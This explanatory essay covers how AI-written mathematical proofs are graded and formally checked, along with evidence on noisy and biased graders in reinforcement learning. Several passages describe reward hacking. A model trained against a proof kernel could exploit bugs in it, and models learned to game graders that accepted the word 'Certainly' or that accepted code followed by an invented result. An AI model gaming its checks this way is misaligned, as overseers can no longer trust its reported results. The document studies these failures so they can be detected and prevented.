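Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. As in June, a pass allowed minor errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports nine passes for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888.

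The organizers introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers, which take up referees' time. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, then submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas on a scale that starts at 0, submitting never lowers the score. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five problems, so its three passes came from only five submissions.

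Citations and writing improved less than correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. Inadequate citations also make grading harder, because a referee has to trace every borrowed result to its source.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

First Proof needed about 30 experts to grade a few dozen proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre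 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae cites Scientific American's report that experts detected the sign error.

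The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the revisions bring the total to 2.4%. These figures are lower limits on the share with errors, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the majority that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first.

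*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that referees research papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven other preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. We can't tell from these cases how often OSVerify misses errors.

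OpenAI took the opposite approach with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced the result on October 26 but is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This spares mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong, but also prevents them from checking it.

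### Translating a proof into a formal language

Formal checking takes much of this work away from referees. It has three stages:

1. Someone, or a model, translates the theorem's statement into a formal language such as Lean's.
2. They translate the argument, filling in every step that the prose leaves out.
3. The proof assistant checks every inference.

A formal proof that passes a proof assistant's check cannot contain a sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts, apply a theorem whose conditions are not met, or rely on an invented citation, because every result it uses must also have a formal proof.

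But a correct formal proof can still prove the wrong statement. Suppose someone tries to express the irrationality of √2 with the plausible-looking statement "for all whole numbers a and b, (a/b)² is not 2". Lean discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 7/5 is 1. The formal statement therefore means only that no whole number has a square of 2, which is obvious because 1² = 1 and 2² = 4. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, since the statement is true.

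A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, including all the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released formal proofs of ten research results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used OpenAI's model to prepare the manuscripts, and the same model then translated each argument into Lean. The release includes a list of the twelve main formal statements, and the list's review status is given as "agent-reviewed". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who wants to check the translation can compare these statements with the intended ones instead of reading 249 pages.

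### Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, and it shows how much can depend on the way a result is stated. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group gives rise to a von Neumann algebra, a system of operators on an infinite-dimensional space. Different groups can give the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that this never happens among groups with two properties. First, every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are roughly copies of the element seen from different positions in the group. Second, the group has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

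A counterexample needs two groups that have these properties and whose algebras are isomorphic (the same apart from the names of their elements), but which are not isomorphic themselves. If the formal statement left out property (T), or defined it too weakly, Lean could accept a proof that was irrelevant to the conjecture. Without property (T), counterexamples are easy to find, because Connes proved in the 1970s that a large class of very different groups all give the same algebra.

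The conclusion of the formal statement also has to match the conjecture. MathWorld describes OpenAI's example as an infinite family of groups in which any two have isomorphic subgroups of finite index. Because the groups themselves are not isomorphic, they refute the claim that the algebra determines the group exactly, but not the weaker claim that it determines the group up to this relation. Someone who took the weaker claim to be the essential part of Connes's conjecture could accept the whole formal proof and still deny that it settled the question.

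MathWorld treats the counterexample as valid and adds that the infinite family also answers a later question by Sorin Popa, who had asked whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in August that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed, and that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Rerunning Lean cannot confirm this, so someone who knows operator algebras has to read the definitions.

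### Whether Lean checked the same proof

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the prose. For example, the invalid proof about √2 uses the false rule that n divides a whenever n divides a². A translator can't prove this rule in Lean but needs it only for n = 2, where it is true. If the translator replaces the rule with that case without saying so, Lean accepts the result, which makes the theorem certain even though the prose proof is still invalid.

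Something similar may have happened with a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalization and verification took another 17. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalization of the results in its paper.

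A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds places where the paper claims more than was proved in Lean. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, whose prose argument has no faithful counterpart in the code. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct. Hansen still thinks that the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

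The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know how the equations behave, but it matters to anyone grading the paper. Comparing each lemma with its formal version would reveal many such differences, as it did here, but someone would still have to read the paper closely.

### The Riemann hypothesis and trust in the checker

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because it has no full prose version. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced his proof in November 2026 and published a four-page note with the Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that the printed proof would be too long for any human to check.

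The statement, by contrast, fits on a few lines. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defined the zeta function, so mathematicians could compare the statement with the familiar one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, which covers both the statement and the proof.

That left the possibility of a fault in Lean itself. Lean relies on its kernel, a small program that checks every inference. If a bug in the kernel lets through a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1, every other statement becomes provable too, because anything follows from a contradiction. Hindustan Times notes that Lean, like other software, has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since separate versions are unlikely to share a bug.

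For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used Lean's official kernel, several checkers by other developers, and two programs called con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checks ran on an inert export of the proof, which kept them separate from any malicious code in the original files.

Such precautions matter more when a model has written the proof. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug in the kernel, but a model rewarded in training for passing the kernel could find one, just as proof-writing models find the errors of other graders. Checking the accepted proofs with a second kernel not used in training would expose most such cases.

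### Formal checks as a reward for prose

A formal check is an attractive reward because a confident tone cannot influence it. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used one to train four small models on logic puzzles. One such puzzle might be to decide whether Alex has access to a system, given some rules about who does. A model might infer that Alex has no access because managers have access and Alex is not a manager. This is a fallacy, because Alex may have access for another reason, such as being an engineer.

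In the method, called PROOF-R1, the model first reasons freely and then writes its proof as a list of steps. Each step names the earlier statements it depends on, its conclusion and the rule of logic it uses. A solver looks for a situation in which those statements are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows, and later steps may use it. Each step then earns a reward:

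| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Step badly formed | 0 |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 0.1 |
| Conclusion follows, but the step misuses its rule or adds nothing | 0.3 |
| Step passes every check | 1 |

Training compares this reward with the recent average for steps that use the same rule. If that average is 0.8, a step that passes gains 0.2 and one whose conclusion doesn't follow loses 0.7. The model therefore can't gain much by padding its proof with steps that use rules it always applies correctly. A second part of the reward is based on the final answer and goes only to the steps that the answer depends on.

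Zhang and colleagues report that PROOF-R1 made all four models more accurate on three sets of puzzles. The steps also passed formal checks more often than those from competing methods.

The experiment shows that formal checks can reward individual steps, but it avoids translation, the hardest part of doing so for mathematical prose. The puzzles' premises were already written in formal logic, and the models wrote their steps in a form that the solver could read. An ordinary proof would first need to be translated, and the reward would then depend on the translator's errors. Suppose half of a model's proofs are valid, and the translator produces a working Lean version of 60% of the valid ones. If it also repairs 20% of the invalid ones without reporting the changes, so that they pass, a quarter of the rewarded proofs are invalid. Training would favour faulty proofs that are easy to repair over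 valid ones that are hard to translate.

Nearly every informal proof leaves out steps and would fail if the translator could add nothing, so the translator has to fill routine gaps without repairing mistakes. LeanEuclid managed this for Euclid's geometry by restricting what its solver may do. Other areas of mathematics have no agreed limit of this kind, so someone has to decide how large a gap the translator may fill.

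## What disagreement does to training and evaluation

Two qualified graders may disagree about a proof because one has made a mistake or because they apply different standards. Random mistakes weaken the signal in the grades but rarely reverse it. Different standards may leave no single correct grade and change what the grades measure.

### Random errors

Suppose a grader accepts invalid proofs at a rate a and rejects valid ones at a rate b, whatever their style. A proof that is valid with probability p then passes with probability

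(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, this pass rate is also the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for automatic graders in general. With a = b = 0.05, a writer whose proofs are valid 30% of the time passes 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 32% of the time, and one whose proofs are valid 40% of the time passes 41% of the time. The better writer still passes more often, and the gap shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 9.

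The two writers stay in the correct order as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1, the grader accepts valid and invalid proofs equally often, and above 1 it accepts invalid ones more often. Even below 1, an evaluator needs more proofs to separate the two writers as reliably as with perfect grades. The number needed rises by about a quarter when both error rates are 5%, and roughly triples when both are 20%.

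Real graders can meet this condition even if they are far from perfect. On the unusually difficult proofs that Kong and colleagues chose, 1 − a − b was 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both graders would still rank writers correctly on average if their error rates were the same for every writer. But if a grader accepts invalid proofs from one writer more often because of their style, the ranking can be wrong however large the test is.

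### Experiments with noisy rewards

In GRPO, subtracting the group's average score removes the constant a, and the remaining signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − a − b. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when this quantity is 0.5, and makes the model worse when it is negative. They tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and flipping some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs:

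| False acceptances (a) | False rejections (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of the correct programs. False acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections at the same rate. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final result, but they stopped training after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind. Their theory also makes an exception for training that penalizes departures from the original model, where noisy rewards permanently lower the level the model reaches.

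The effect of grading errors on training also depends on how they cluster. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. In one version, they inverted all the verdicts for a problem at once, with a probability of 20%. Late in training, the model's average score was within 1 point of the 89% it reached with correct verdicts, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost 3 points. Inverting verdicts on individual programs did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for inverting whole groups at the same rate. A grader that misjudges particular proofs is closer to the more harmful case, because it distorts the comparison between attempts at the same problem.

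Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to average out, whereas a grader with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built blind spots into a program that marked sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version rejected correct answers in a common format, which only delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format. Other versions accepted any response containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, accuracy reached 85.6% with correct marking but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the model learned to write code followed by an invented result.

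Blind spots that nobody planted can be much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used 250 programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, consistently accept some wrong programs. One copy of a small model was trained with those tests and another with about 100 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The model already wrote such wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common. Evaluating the model with the original tests would have overstated its ability by far more than the tests harmed its training.

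Earlier researchers had reported that a model learned mathematics almost as well from answers that were all wrong as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that wrong answers did more damage than this, because at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed the right ones, training on the rest gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written answers to database questions, and found that training on the uncorrected set gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected set. Of the errors discussed here, these human ones, which came partly from ambiguous questions, are probably the most similar to mistakes in expert grades.

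Developers who know a grader's error rates can try to correct for them. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and b is the share of right answers it rejects. The result equals the true reward on average. They propose a second correction that needs only b, which a developer can estimate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to another grader. In GRPO, they have to apply both corrections after comparing the scores within a group, because the comparison would otherwise cancel out the first. Zhu and Kang found that the second correction did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong. Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but which keys were wrong depended on the question.

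Gupta and Joshi conclude that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The results above fit this conclusion, although 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. None of the experiments above used prose proofs, and proof graders' errors are often persistent rather than random. The high tolerance for random errors is therefore weak evidence that training on proof grades is safe.

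### Estimating errors from agreement

Nobody can observe a grader's error rate without knowing the correct grades, but agreement between graders gives an estimate. If two graders each give a wrong pass/fail verdict with probability e, and do so independently, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore agree with probability

1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 90%, about the level in the Open Proof Corpus, gives e ≈ 0.053.

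The estimate is too low if graders tend to make the same mistakes, because two graders who overlook the same error agree with each other. If each grader is wrong with probability e and the correlation between their errors is r, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e)(1 − r). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when these models chose the better of two responses. With that correlation, 90% agreement would mean each grader is wrong about 13% of the time.

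Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If n graders' errors have an average correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent graders. For the three models above, the result is 1.4. Ten weaker models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. When Hossain and colleagues compared responses on sets of 100 pairs, counting all ten votes as separate evidence sometimes made a difference look statistically significant when a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. For one type of question, this happened in 28% of the sets.

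Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. Some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings, because Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and those people often disagreed. Neither study used proofs, but the same thing can happen with proofs, as it did in the two sets of checks on NVIDIA's olympiad proofs.

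Mistakes that graders share can make the estimated error rate too low, but differences in standards make it too high. Two experts who never overlook anything may still disagree on 10% of proofs because one requires more detail. The formula would then assign each of them a 5% error rate, although neither has made an error by their own standard.

### Rewards for disputed steps

The formula for random errors assumes that every proof is either valid or invalid. Suppose instead that 60% of qualified graders accept a proof containing a short step, and 95% accept it when the writer spells the step out. If a randomly chosen grader marks each proof, the short version scores 0.60 on average and the long version scores 0.95, so training favours the long version. This is mostly harmless, since readers who would have accepted the short version only have to read a few extra lines.

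The result changes if all the graders come from one school. If their school accepts the short step, both versions get about the same reward, and training does not encourage the writer to spell it out. If their school rejects it, the short version gets no reward and the writer soon stops producing it. In Inglis and colleagues' study, applied mathematicians were more willing than pure mathematicians to accept the calculus argument, so a panel drawn from only one of these groups could teach a proof writer that group's habits. A high agreement figure would not rule this out, because the panel's members would agree with each other.

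A majority vote can hide a dispute even when the panel is mixed. The short version wins the vote 60 to 40, so it gets the same label as the long version. A reward model trained on these labels will tend to score the two versions equally, and the proof writer gets no signal that many readers reject the short one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem that a model applying a contested criterion has to choose one interpretation. When one model grades every proof in a training run, its interpretation becomes the standard for all of them.

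Adding detail does not settle every dispute. An intuitionist will reject the proof about √2^√2 however carefully the writer explains it, because the objection is to the method. Training with such graders would favour the alternative proof that uses √2 and log₂ 9. A harder theorem may have no known alternative proof, and the writer would then get no reward from these graders.

The experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that a strict standard is safer than a lenient one for steps that a writer can spell out. Consistently rejecting a format only delayed learning, because the model found another way to write its answers. A grader that always accepts a vague phrase such as "it is easy to see" may reward the phrase even when the step is false. However, a strict grader also withholds rewards from valid proofs and encourages long explanations that few readers need.

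### How disputed proofs can reorder a leaderboard

A dispute that affects only a few proofs can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that all graders accept | 50 | 56 |
| Proofs with a disputed step | 12 | 2 |
| Score if disputed steps pass | 62 | 58 |
| Score if disputed steps fail | 50 | 56 |

Model A wins if disputed steps pass, and model B wins if they fail. If each disputed proof scores the share of graders who accept it, the models tie when that share is exactly 60%. A larger test makes the ranking more reliable when errors are random, but here a test ten times as large would multiply all these numbers by about ten and still not settle which model is better.

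In the second round of First Proof, the winner finished only one problem ahead of the next two systems. Most of the passes were proofs that needed minor revisions, a category whose limits some referees had found unclear. Interpreting those limits slightly more strictly or loosely could have changed the order of the top three, but could not plausibly have lifted the last system to first place.

### Ways to handle disagreement

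One option is to fix a standard before grading starts. The instructions can name the intended reader, list the theorems that a proof may cite and give examples of acceptable gaps. This makes grades more comparable and makes clear what a pass means. The chosen standard may still be the wrong one, and some cases remain unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that choosing one interpretation of a term may still leave its boundary fuzzy. For example, graders who agree to accept any step a graduate student would find obvious can still disagree about which steps those are.

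Another option is to have two graders read each proof and call in a third when they disagree. If each grader is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the final verdict is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the third grader reads fewer than one proof in ten. The procedure hardly helps when graders really dispute whether a step is acceptable. If 60% of graders would accept the step, a panel following this procedure would accept it about 65% of the time, and two separate panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time, compared with 48% for two single graders.

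Combining judgments also works less well when the graders share a blind spot. *QEDBENCH* acknowledges that it may undercount valid but unusual proofs even though several experts settled its grades. A more varied panel of model graders can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of three strong models was still slightly more accurate than one of all eleven (93.3% compared with 91.5%).

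Requiring every grader to accept a proof reduces wrong passes, and Grayzel found that this rule also gave the most consistent results over four repeated runs. However, it lets a minority of graders reject a disputed step. A step that 60% of graders accept would pass a panel of three only 22% of the time.

Evaluators can instead keep the spread of marks. A proof that 60% of graders accept would score 0.6, and the reported results would show how many proofs were disputed. In training, this reward would be less noisy than one random grader's verdict and would still favour spelling the step out. But a score of 0.6 can have different causes. If 40% of the graders found an error that the others overlooked, the proof should get 0. Graders should therefore mark the proof independently, then read each other's objections and mark it again. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect differences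 in their standards.

The form of the question also affects the spread of marks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate real differences in interpretation from mistakes and from the effect of forcing people to choose one answer. Two graders might both consider either 0.5 or 1 reasonable for Hardy and Wright's proof about √2, yet they may seem to disagree if each has to pick one mark. Guerdan and colleagues let people select every answer they consider reasonable. In a test on possibly toxic comments, the usual method of choosing an automatic judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the judge their method picked. Nobody appears to have repeated this with proofs.

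The remaining option is to abstain from grading disputed proofs. In training, developers can leave these proofs out, as DeepSeek did with some unresolved ones, but the proof-writing model then learns nothing about how to avoid the dispute. In evaluation, abstaining works better if the evaluator reports what is missing. In the example, the scores would be 50 to 62 for model A and 56 to 58 for model B, so readers could see that the winner depends on the standard. An evaluator who dropped the disputed proofs would hide the dispute by reporting 50 out of 88 for A and 56 out of 98 for B, which are both about 57%.

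Evaluators can combine these methods by fixing a standard, using adjudication to remove mistakes, and reporting the proofs that remain in dispute separately. For training, a standard that requires writers to spell out disputed steps is probably the most practical, because it satisfies most graders and makes proofs only slightly longer. Disputes about methods need to be handled separately, since extra detail cannot settle them.

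### Are proofs a hard-to-verify task?

Some researchers hope that success with proofs will carry over to other tasks whose results no program can check. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result presented it as progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". They worked in prose rather than Lean because they wanted general methods. One of them, Alex Wei, said that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than anyone can formalize.

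In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a commenter objected that proofs are not a good example of a hard-to-verify task, and wanted results in a harder field or convincing technical arguments before believing that the method would generalize. The disagreement is partly about what counts as hard to verify. Proofs are harder to verify than numerical answers but easier than business strategies or theories in moral philosophy, which experts may still dispute after years of discussion.

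OpenAI's own grading supports the commenter to some extent. According to Sequoia Capital, three former olympiad medallists graded each proof and agreed unanimously. Unlike most prose, proofs can also be checked by formalizing them. A model that learns to recognize valid inferences might become very good at proofs without becoming better at judging a strategy. On the other hand, the training method needs only a grader whose scores usually favour better work, not a formal check.

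The effect of disagreement on the method depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose they agree on only 60% of pass/fail verdicts. If all their disagreements were independent random errors, each expert would be wrong about 28% of the time. Rad and colleagues calculate that training on their verdicts would then take a little more than twice as long as training on perfect ones, but would still work. If the experts disagree because they value different things, more training only brings the model closer to the values of whoever supplied the grades.

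Better graders do not solve that problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used marking schemes for medical and scientific questions. With a weak grader, the undeserved share of newly awarded credit grew during training. Training with a strong grader prevented this and made the model better at satisfying the scheme, but judges who did not use the scheme still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

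Success with olympiad proofs is therefore good evidence that training can work without a program to check the answers, at least when experts mostly agree, but it provides little evidence about fields where they don't. A more informative test would be to train a model in such a field on grades from one group of experts and have a second group, with different views, judge the model's output.
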